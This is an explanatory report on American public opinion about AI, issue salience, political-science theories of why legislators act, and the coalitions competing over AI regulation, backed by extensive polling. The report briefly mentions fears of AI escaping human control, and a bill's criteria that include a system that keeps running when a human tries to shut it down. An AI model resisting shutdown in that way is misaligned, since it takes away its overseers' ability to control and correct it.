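# Public opinion on AI, the political incentive to regulate it, and which AI safety coalitions succeed

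## The question and the groups involved

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) govern how companies build, sell and use AI systems. In the United States, Congress and the fifty state legislatures can pass such laws, and voters in some states can pass them directly through ballot measures. Most Americans want more laws on AI. In August 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, the Pew Research Center found that 67 percent of respondents worried that government would not go far enough in regulating generative AI, as Governing (2023) reported. The Annenberg Public Policy Center has since found that 65 percent of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, while 8 percent think it has done too much. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans favored stricter regulation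 in October 2026.

The results in law have been much less even. In November 2026 voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited data centers, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most capable AI systems, and a year later signed a milder one, SB 53. The United States Senate voted 99 to 1 against a provision to stop states from regulating AI, but by early December 2026 Congress had imposed no general safety duties on AI developers. The federal government did have a set of voluntary principles, which six companies accepted in September 2026. Reuters noted that the principles state no consequences for a company that ignores them.

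So public opinion does not determine which laws pass, and people who worry about AI risk face a practical choice. They can join a broad coalition, an alliance of groups that back the same measure for different reasons, and accept the measures it can agree on. Or they can hold to a principled position, a demand they will not weaken to gain allies or votes.

### Support, salience and visible regulation

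Support is the share of people who say they favor a policy when asked. Salience is how much an issue weighs in a person's vote or attention, whichever side the person takes. Gallup has asked about something close to each. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that in 2025, 80 percent of adults said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly. When Gallup asked Americans in September 2026 to name the country's most important problem, 1 percent gave an answer that it classifies under "advancement of computers/technology", and 13 percent named the cost of living (*Most Important Problem*). A senator who looked only at the 80 percent would expect to lose votes by opposing AI rules, but the 1 percent suggests that few voters would notice.

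Political scientists have a formula for the difference. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, writes a voter's regard for a politician as

$$U_i = a_0 + B \sum_{j} b_{ij}\,|S_{ij} - Q_j|^x + u_i$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the position of voter $i$ on issue $j$, which captures support, and $b_{ij}$ is the weight the voter gives the issue, which captures salience. $Q_j$ is the politician's position. $B$ is negative, so the politician loses favor as the distance between the two positions grows. The exponent $x$ lets that loss grow faster than the distance, $a_0$ is a baseline, and $u_i$ covers everything else. If a voter's weight on AI is 0.01, a politician can disagree strongly with that voter on AI and lose almost no favor. Because each voter's weights sum to one, AI can gain weight only if some other issue loses it.

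The same formula shows a weakness in Gallup's question. For Wlezien, an issue is a problem to the extent that people are not getting what they want, so the answer to the question is the one issue on which weight multiplied by distance is largest. A voter may care a lot about AI and still answer "inflation", so the 1 percent probably understates how much AI matters. Direct questions produce far larger numbers. Fox News found that 77 percent of registered voters considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But a respondent can call every issue on a list very important, as Good Authority (2024), a site where political scientists explain their research, points out. AI looks less important when it is compared with other issues. In October 2023, regulating AI came 11th among 15 priorities tested by Morning Consult, according to Axios' *Poll* (2023).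 Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, tried replacing the word "problem" with "issue", got very similar answers, and concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive".

Visible regulation means rules that voters can easily see and credit to a named politician, whatever their effect on risk. In 2026, for example, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centers, the buildings full of servers on which AI systems run. According to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, the advocacy group Public Citizen then found that Texas was still issuing some permits, and the state had to shut down its automatic permit system. By contrast, requiring AI developers to hire outside auditors might lower risk a good deal, but hardly any voter would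 ever see an audit.

Politicians have to consider opposition as well as visibility. The path of least resistance is the available measure that brings a politician the most electoral gain with the least opposition from organized groups. An obscure rule that few people oppose can fit this definition better than a popular, visible rule that rich opponents will fight.

### Legal and campaign terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier-safety law requires their developers to prevent or report severe harm. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced one such federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in June 2026. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the bill's main requirements as incident reports, independent audits and continuing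 safety assessments. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Under floor preemption, a federal law overrides only weaker state laws, so states can keep or pass stricter ones. In November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, was reworking the bill toward floor preemption, according to a Politico report summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

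A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from campaign finance records that two rival networks of AI super PACs spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries.

### The camps and what they want

AI safety groups worry that AI systems might cause a catastrophe by escaping human control or helping someone kill on a large scale. Many want frontier-safety laws that require testing, audits and incident reports. Others, such as PauseAI, want governments to halt work on more capable models, and some want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, comes closest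 to these stronger demands. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the abilities to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorization and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. A model could arguably do all three and still fall well short of superintelligence in the usual sense.

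Consumer, labor, child-protection and civil rights organizations concentrate on harms that people already suffer or expect soon. In *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), Public Citizen presses lawmakers to adopt strict rules, especially to protect children online, and to reject any bar on state laws. Labor's concerns lie behind proposals such as Senator Mark Warner's National Workforce Transition Fund, which would pay for retraining and for grants to employers who keep their staff. Civil rights groups want companies to test the software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and to open it to audit. All these organizations compete with AI safety groups more for attention than for approval. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC pollsters it was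 highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

AI itself is often a side issue for local opponents of data centers. An August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, reported in the Talking Points Memo article, found that 65 percent opposed having a data center in their community. When asked why in their own words, 28 percent of respondents cited the environment, 15 percent cited noise and other damage to their quality of life, 10 percent cited utility bills, and 13 percent cited distrust of AI or the industry. These opponents want moratoria, bans, or rules that make operators pay the full cost of the power and infrastructure they need, as Representative Greg Landsman's No Harm Data Centers Act would. None of these measures would regulate how companies train or test models. Some politicians do connect data centers with AI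 development. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan in 2026, built his campaign on opposition to local data centers and also called for a pause on AI development.

Populists on the left and right set ordinary people against a rich and powerful industry. On the left, Sanders wants a full moratorium on new data centers as well as his superintelligence ban. On the right, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida backs a "Citizen Bill of Rights for AI" with privacy protections and limits on data-center construction, according to Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has joined the Democrat Chris Murphy in a bill that would let people hacked by AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) sue the agents' developers and operators. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, has also called for federal action.

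Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, has called for more regulation. Its political ally is Public First, a network founded by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, to back candidates who want to regulate AI. Public First supports states' right to make their own AI rules, according to Futurism's *Groups Set Up to Shill AI and Data Centers*. WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes Anthropic as a backer of super PACs, but Sledge reports more specifically that the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money go to elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network.

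The companies and investors that favor little regulation have several super PACs. The largest network, Leading the Future, has backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, reports that it wants one national framework in place of state regulation. An early ad from this side warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the aim as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Meta's super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, works against regulation at the state level. Innovation Council Action, backed by Trump's adviser David Sacks, supports only candidates who commit to the president's plan to concentrate authority over AI in the federal executive.

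### Timeline

- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047.
- July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.
- August 2025: Leading the Future launches.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- June 2026: Obernolte introduces the FRONTIER Act.
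- September 2026: Six companies accept the voluntary White House accord.
- November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress in the midterm elections.
- November 2026: House members of both parties launch an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

A poll measures how many people choose each answer to a particular question, but they might choose a different policy if offered other options. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, respondents chose mandatory safety standards for advanced AI whenever that option was available. The institute, which advocates AI regulation, posed most of its policy questions as forced choices and paired each option with the strongest objection to it. This is a harder test of support than a yes-or-no question, but the institute still decided which options and objections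 respondents saw.

Experiments provide better evidence about causes. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can measure each feature's effect. A message test compares how different arguments change people's views or willingness to act. Random assignment removes the worry that the people who saw one version already differed from those who saw another. However, these experiments do not reproduce a campaign, in which opponents respond and months may pass between the argument and the vote.

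Voters make real choices in elections, but each choice has many causes. Exit polls try to separate these causes by asking voters what mattered. Edwards-Levy (2025), in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*, explains that CNN's poll combines interviews at polling places with thousands taken before election day, and advises readers to treat the numbers as estimates, especially before pollsters have adjusted them to the final count. Voters' reports about themselves pose a deeper problem. Leeper and Robison, in *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, conclude that the importance people say they attach to an issue plays an insignificant role in how they vote. This calls for caution about the NBC News exit poll of November 2026, in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Nazzaro and Frazin describe the same answers as about data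 centers alone, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from a separate exit poll that data centers were not voters' most crucial issue.

How campaigns behave is also evidence, though less direct. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, and argues that Democratic campaigns would not have paid for them without favorable polls and message tests. This is reasonable evidence of what campaign managers believed, but it does not show whether the advertisements moved votes. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group and has an interest in whether they did.

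Histories of laws can show who objected to a clause and what a bill's sponsors gave up to get it passed. They can also trace the effect of a focusing event, a sudden, widely reported incident that moves an issue up the political agenda. But nobody can test whether SB 53 would have passed if its sponsors had refused to compromise. Studies of coalitions in other policy fields add more cases, but applying them to AI requires assuming that AI politics works in a similar way.

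The groups' own statements are good evidence of what they want but weak evidence of what worked. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the midterm results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Public First had spent the campaign trying to defeat those efforts.

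## Why politicians act, or do not, on public opinion

Mayhew's *Congress* (1974) divides what members of Congress do to win votes into three activities. Advertising means spreading the member's name and a pleasant image with little mention of any issue. Credit claiming means persuading people that the member personally caused the government to do something they wanted. Position taking means publicly stating a judgment that people will like, in a speech, a letter to a constituent or a recorded vote.

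Members of Congress can most easily claim credit for small things. One of Mayhew's examples is a dam. It serves one district, whose representative seems to have helped get it built, and voters may thank the representative even if he or she did nothing. Few people would believe a member who claimed to have curbed inflation, because many other members would have backed the same bill and voters have no easy way to check who did the work. A law to prevent AI catastrophes is more like the inflation bill than the dam. It would reduce risk across the whole country, and if it worked, there would be no event for a member to point to. A governor probably has a more believable claim, because he or she signs or vetoes a bill alone, although Mayhew wrote only about Congress.

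Mayhew made an exception for small audiences that follow Congress closely. In the 1960s the postal unions watched the House and Senate Post Office committees and gave money and volunteers to members who helped them on salary bills. An AI safety group or an AI company could do the same for a member who adds or removes an audit requirement in committee, even if no ordinary voter hears about it.

Position taking is easier still, because a member can do it without achieving a result. One House member told an interviewer that constituents showed no interest in the fact that he had sponsored a bill, so he began to stress his support for it instead. By the same logic, a senator can gain from backing a popular AI bill that has no chance of passing, and the senator has little electoral reason to ask whether it would reduce risk. Mayhew expected members who feared defeat to be the ones who tried out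 new issues. Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington, for example, took up consumer protection after a surprisingly narrow win in 1962.

As Mayhew conceded, it is hard to test how much any of this matters at the polls. Almost anything a member does can count as taking a position, so it is hard to say what evidence would refute the position-taking part of the theory. The evidence on credit claiming is better. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), a working paper from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, reports that people believe legislators' claims and respond well to them, and that legislators who make more claims are more effective. But few people hear the claims. This suggests that a sponsor of AI legislation would have more trouble reaching voters than convincing them.

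### Who pays and who benefits

Mayhew's theory concerns what voters can see, while the political scientist James Q. Wilson looked at who gains and who loses. Wilson doubted the economic theory that industries capture their regulators, so he sent students to study government agencies, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, a summary of the 1980 book of that name. In the book's concluding chapter, he classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The table below gives an example of each type from Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), a set of teaching notes, and adds an AI policy that seems to fit.

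| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's name for the politics | Stanford's example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few | A few | Interest group politics | Telecommunications | Making AI companies pay artists for training data |
| Many | A few | Client politics | Rivers and harbors projects | A tax break for data centers |
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing tax loopholes | A frontier-safety law |
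| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Welfare increases | Retraining paid for from general taxes |

A frontier-safety law imposes costs on a handful of developers, each of which has a strong reason to hire lobbyists. It benefits everyone, but each person gains too little, and too uncertainly, to spend much time supporting it. Wilson thought such laws needed a policy entrepreneur, someone who rouses the public to act in its own interest, often by exposing a scandal or using a crisis.

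Environmental law has the same structure. Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, calls people who want clean air a classic example of a large, disorganized group seeking a benefit that is small for each of them. Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970 and the Clean Water Act in 1972, even though polluters would usually be expected to defeat such a group. Diffuse benefits therefore make a law harder to pass but do not rule it out.

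Gustavsson (1980) points out in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* that Wilson's categories apply to changes in policy. A bill's sponsors can therefore change its politics by changing whom it burdens or benefits. Hawley and Murphy's bill on hacking by AI agents, for example, would give a large stake to a smaller group, including the victims and their lawyers. Limits on a data center benefit its neighbors, who already know one another and can fill a town meeting. The table is only a rough guide, however. Wilson's book rests on chapters by nine authors about nine regulatory programs, and DeLong's review of the book, *Models of Regulation*, found its overall approach diffuse.

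Companies sometimes support regulation. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle recalls joining the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many already knew it, and that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in removing costly rules. He named his explanation after two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they removed the legal competition. Regulators were content too, since the laws were easy to administer.

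Yandle also explains why a regulator might prefer a crude rule to an efficient one. A simple rule that applies to everyone gives the regulator fewer decisions to get wrong, is easier to enforce and looks fair. A ban on certain AI companions for children has these advantages over a requirement that developers keep catastrophic risk below an acceptable level, because a regulator enforcing that requirement would have to decide what level is acceptable and how to measure it.

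If Yandle is right, AI safety groups should look for companies that would profit from a safety rule, such as auditing firms or large developers whose smaller rivals would struggle to comply. The danger is that such a company will press for the version of the rule that best protects its business. The bootleggers, for example, did not care whether people drank less. The theory is also loose. Nearly every law helps some business, so an economist who looks for a bootlegger afterwards will usually find one. Yandle himself calls the theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, though others have applied it to subjects as different as antitrust and the North American Free Trade Agreement.

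### Business influence when few people are watching

In Wilson's table, the public's lack of interest results from small individual stakes. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that the level of public interest determines how much power business has. His main finding in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012) is that the more the public cares about an issue, the less disproportionate influence managers' organizations can have over its rules. Like Wlezien, he means an issue's importance relative to other issues, according to *Quiet politics* (2011), a commentary on his work.

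Culpepper developed the argument by studying the rules on corporate control, which govern who can take over a company, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters care about those rules, so parties and legislatures largely leave them alone and organized managers get to write them. According to the summary of his book, the managers' main tools are their lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, both of which he ranks above campaign donations. Managers also know much more about the subject than the officials who regulate it. Culpepper contrasts these rules with those on executive pay, an issue that angers voters and that he examines in a chapter called *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay*.

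The details of a frontier-safety law, such as which tests a developer must run and what counts as a reportable incident, are technical and dull, and AI companies understand them better than anyone in a legislature. On Culpepper's account, companies would have the most influence over these details, even after a noisy campaign had forced the legislature to pass some law. A safety group that won the public argument would still need experts to help legislators write the definitions.

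Mark A. Smith's study of business lobbying, as described in the policy journal American Affairs, supports the other half of the argument, that business loses when the public is paying attention. Smith examined more than 2,000 issues on which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber, one of the country's biggest spenders on lobbying, tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. The proposed explanation is that issues important enough to unite business often draw public attention, which gives politicians an electoral reason to resist. A single company quietly asking for one exemption may therefore do better than all of business openly fighting a bill.

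Salience can also change. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the introduction to a 2021 collection of articles on Culpepper's idea, argues that salience is socially constructed rather than a fixed property of a policy area. Advocates can try to raise it, and companies can try to keep it low. In the same collection, Culpepper's *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) concludes that quiet lobbying still seems active despite the rise of populism. Public anger at technology companies might therefore produce tough rules on the issues people are angry about while leaving the rest of AI policy to the companies.

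### Focusing events and the decline of attention

A focusing event can raise salience faster than any campaign. The best-known theory of lawmaking to include this idea is in Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transportation policy. Kingdon describes three mostly independent streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often years before there is demand for them. The political stream consists of elections, changes of administration and shifts in the national mood. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to join the three streams, and it usually closes quickly.

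After an accident, legislators want to act within weeks and tend to take up proposals that already exist, so specialists' preparation matters as much as the event. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) compared natural disasters with industrial accidents and found that an event's effect depends partly on who is organized around the subject when it happens. A frightening AI incident would most help groups that had a bill ready, which might not be AI safety groups. If the incident involved children, child-protection organizations would have a simpler story than AI safety groups, and probably a simpler bill.

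Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, explains why such chances are short. He argues that American public attention rarely stays fixed on one domestic issue for long, even when the problem remains unsolved. His issue-attention cycle has five stages:

1. A bad condition exists and alarms some experts, but the public has hardly noticed it.
2. Dramatic events, or something else, alarm the public, which also becomes confident that government can solve the problem soon.
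3. People gradually realize that a solution would cost a lot and require sacrifices, often because many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Some people become discouraged, others avoid a threatening subject, others get bored, and interest declines.
5. The problem enters a long period of little attention, with occasional revivals.

Not every problem goes through the cycle. Downs thought that the ones that do generally share three features: most people do not suffer from the problem directly, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not, or is no longer, exciting. AI fits the second feature well, since many people use AI products and rich companies sell them. The first fits today's harms better than a future catastrophe, which could hurt everyone. The third may fit less well, because AI companies keep releasing new systems,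 and new incidents could keep people interested in AI for longer than they were in smog or traffic.

Public attention can create institutions that outlast it. Downs noted that the agencies and programs created at the height of public interest almost always survive, and gave the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded for the War on Poverty, as an example. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compared public concern with organizational activity in the US government and found that activity peaked either when concern did or in the period immediately afterwards. This does not prove that concern caused the activity, since a war or a recession could raise both. But it supports the view that a group that expects attention to fade should prioritize getting an institution, such as an agency with its own staff, over a promise to act later.

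Journalists play a large part in the decline. Washington Monthly reports that the political scientist Danny Hayes, writing about mass shootings, observed that a dramatic event brings a surge of coverage that inevitably falls unless new events follow. The same article notes that the media find it hard to build a compelling story around consensus. Broad agreement that government should regulate AI may therefore make the issue less newsworthy than one the parties fight over.

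### How often policy matches opinion

These theories suggest that opinion should affect policy more when people care about the issue. The most general test is Burstein (2003), *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, a review of 30 statistical studies. Public opinion had an effect in about three quarters of the cases in which researchers measured one, and in at least a third the effect was large enough to matter for policy. The effect was stronger on salient issues. It generally remained when researchers took interest groups and parties into account, though few studies had good data on them. But researchers can only study issues that pollsters have asked about, and those are mostly issues already in the news. Burstein therefore warned against generalizing, and the figure for obscure issues is probably lower.

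Public opinion can influence policy even when the majority often doesn't get its way. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) estimated public support in each American state for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and education. National surveys include too few people from small states to give reliable results for them, so the study estimated opinion for each type of person in each state, then weighted each type by its share of the state's population. States where a policy was more popular were much more likely to have adopted it, but state policy agreed with the majority only about half the time.

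The two results are compatible. If raising support for a policy from 40 to 70 percent raised its chance of becoming law from 10 to 45 percent, opinion would matter a great deal, but a 70 percent majority would still lose more often than it won. Lax and Phillips found that policy matched opinion more often on salient issues and in states with more professional legislatures. Their findings are directly relevant to AI because states have passed most American AI laws.

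Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, studied whose opinions influence policy. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed national policy changes, and estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile. They also recorded whether each change happened within four years and which of 43 powerful interest groups supported or opposed it. When considered alone, greater support from the middle group was associated with a higher chance of adoption. When the model also included the preferences of the affluent and the positions of the interest groups, the middle group's estimated influence fell almost to zero. Even when 80 percent of the public favored a change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time.

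Critics answered that the data cannot easily separate the influence of the two income groups, because the groups usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the middle and the affluent disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. On those, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent, a gap too small to suggest oligarchy. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, objected among other things that the full model explains only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. Gilens and Page had already accepted that ordinary citizens often get what they want, but argued that this happens because the affluent agree with them.

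Most proposed policy changes fail, whoever favors them. Neither side in the dispute over income contests this, and it may matter more for AI regulation than the dispute does. A bill can be stopped at many points in American lawmaking, and companies that want no new rules need to win at only one of them. Supporters of state AI laws have the same advantage when Congress considers overriding those laws, because they are then defending the status quo.

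Politicians may also be wrong about what voters want. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) surveyed 3,765 state-level politicians in 2012 and 2014. It asked them to guess what share of people in their districts held particular views on nine issues, and compared their guesses with estimates from opinion surveys. Politicians of both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans overestimated it more. One likely cause is that Republican citizens contacted legislators more often, especially Republican legislators. AI was not among the issues, so the study does not show which way politicians misjudge opinion on it. But if legislators hear about AI mainly from company lobbyists, they could easily underestimate support for regulation, and calls from constituents might correct the error more cheaply than advertising.

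### A worked example

A simple formula brings several of these ideas together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of any real vote. Suppose that a legislator is deciding whether to vote for an AI bill:

$$\text{Net gain} = s \times c \times (p - o) - L$$

Here $s$ is the share of voters for whom the issue is decisive, $c$ is the share who learn how the legislator voted, and $p$ and $o$ are the shares for and against the bill. $L$ is the share of the vote the legislator loses to opponents' advertising.

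Suppose 70 percent of voters favor the bill and 20 percent oppose it, 30 percent learn of the vote, and advertising loses the legislator 1 percentage point. If AI is decisive for 2 percent of voters, the legislator gains 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.50 from them, or 0.3 points, where 0.50 is the gap between support and opposition. After the advertising, the legislator is 0.7 points worse off for siding with a large majority. With the same level of support, if AI is decisive for 10 percent, the gain is 1.5 points and the legislator ends up 0.5 points better off. The legislator breaks even when $s$, the share of voters for whom AI is decisive, is about 6.7 percent.

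| Bill | $s$ | $c$ | $p - o$ | $L$ (points) | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed by companies, few voters care | 2% | 30% | 50 points | 1 | −0.7 |
| Opposed by companies, more voters care | 10% | 30% | 50 points | 1 | +0.5 |
| Opposed by companies, hardly noticed | 10% | 5% | 50 points | 1 | −0.75 |
| Visible, but too weak for companies to fight | 10% | 30% | 50 points | 0 | +1.5 |
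| Hardly noticed, and nobody fights it | 10% | 5% | 50 points | 0 | +0.25 |

Suppose the third bill requires independent audits that would greatly reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and the fourth only requires chatbots to display a warning. The legislator scores 2.25 points higher with the warning, because voters notice it and companies can tolerate it. The formula doesn't measure how much a bill reduces risk. The fifth bill shows that a strong but obscure measure can still benefit the legislator if its sponsors find a version that no rich opponent thinks worth fighting, or attach it to a visible bill that voters already like.

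The formula also suggests that an advertisement attacking a legislator for regulating AI could help the legislator where most people favor regulation. The advertisement tells more voters about the vote, which raises $c$. Opponents can avoid this by attacking the legislator on crime or taxes instead.

Several of the assumptions inflate the legislator's estimated electoral gain. The formula counts every decisive voter who agrees with the vote as a new supporter, although some would have supported the legislator anyway. It also assumes that people who care intensely about AI split the same way as everyone else. If the few people for whom AI is decisive mostly work for AI companies, $p - o$ could be negative among them, even with 70 percent of the public in favor.

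Other omissions concern how legislatures work. Donors can fund a legislator's campaign as well as attacks on it, and a promise of money can affect a vote long before any advertisement runs. Party leaders control committee seats and the schedule. Mayhew thought they put minimal pressure on members' votes. *Mr. Mayhew, Meet Mr. DeLay* (Abramowitz, 2002) contrasts that view with the later Congress of Tom DeLay, a Republican leader known for enforcing party discipline. Committees compete for control of subjects, and a chair can let a bill die without a recorded vote, which leaves voters nothing to reward or punish.

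Legislators also act on their own beliefs. One who thinks that advanced AI could kill millions of people may vote for regulation despite a loss of 0.7 points, and one who thinks that regulation would hand the technology to China may vote against it despite a similar loss. Legislators in safe seats can lose that much and still win.

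## What opinion polls show about AI

Polls are best at measuring two of the quantities in that formula, the shares of people for and against a policy. By autumn 2026, most Americans told pollsters they wanted slower AI development and more regulation. The size of the majority depended heavily on the question asked, and few people put AI among the issues they cared about most.

### Worry about AI and support for rules

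The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace. According to the Los Angeles Times, about 8 in 10 wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, but only about half wanted it to give high priority to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

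ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from October 9 to 13. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which carried ABC's report, 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good. Respondents were more positive about AI's effect on them personally, which 50 percent called good and 49 percent called bad. Two-thirds said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

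The ABC poll also asked about particular harms. The share who saw a high risk was 73 percent for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent for the loss of many jobs, 62 percent for people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, 54 percent for greater economic inequality and 33 percent for human extinction. A third is a large share for a risk that extreme, and about as many people saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier. But about twice as many were worried about hacking or jobs, which gives politicians a more popular reason to regulate AI. AI safety groups can appeal to the fear of hacking, since the tests they want for dangerous models would also cover models that can break into computers. Fear of job losses leads more naturally to other laws, such as laws that fund retraining.

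British opinion looks similar. *What the UK public thinks about AI*, by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, uses a YouGov survey from December 2025 with an effective sample of 2,774 adults. The survey found that 69 percent were concerned about the future of AI and 19 percent were excited. It also found that 85 percent supported stronger laws to make AI safe, while 10 percent preferred voluntary industry guidelines. Yet 80 percent distrusted the government's ability to control AI. Support for regulation was much less decisive when caution might disadvantage patients. The public split almost evenly on whether technology companies should get patient data from the National Health Service to improve services.

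### Party, age and class

In June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to a Pew Research Center analysis reposted as *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). From 2021 until then, Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to feel this way. In October 2025, University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults and found that AI was not a polarized issue.

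A year later Democrats were clearly more negative than Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In the ABC poll, 63 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans called it bad for society. Pew asked different questions, so the size of the shift is uncertain. One plausible cause is that Trump supports fast development and has called warnings about AI a "hoax", which gives his supporters a reason to defend it. Among Republicans, 80 percent of those who identify with his MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with only 49 percent of the rest.

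The parties agree more about aims. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation should be priorities. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The gap was larger on the government's record, with 80 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans telling ABC that it had not done enough to regulate AI. Some Democrats were probably expressing a view of the president, but that is less likely to explain the Republicans' answers, since their own party ran the government.

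Some arguments for regulation would therefore hold a bipartisan coalition together better than others. Majorities in both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking, but 66 percent of Democrats and only 36 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of inequality. For extinction, the figures were 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans.

Neither party has the public's confidence on AI. AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. In the ABC poll the figures were 26, 19 and 49 percent. Different answer options may explain much of the gap between the two "neither" figures, because nearly 2 in 10 AP-NORC respondents said they trusted both parties equally, and ABC's percentages leave little room for that answer. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in February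 and March had also found little trust in either party. Only about half of each party's supporters told AP-NORC that their party would handle AI better. Either party could probably still win voters on the issue, and neither would give up much of an advantage by working with the other.

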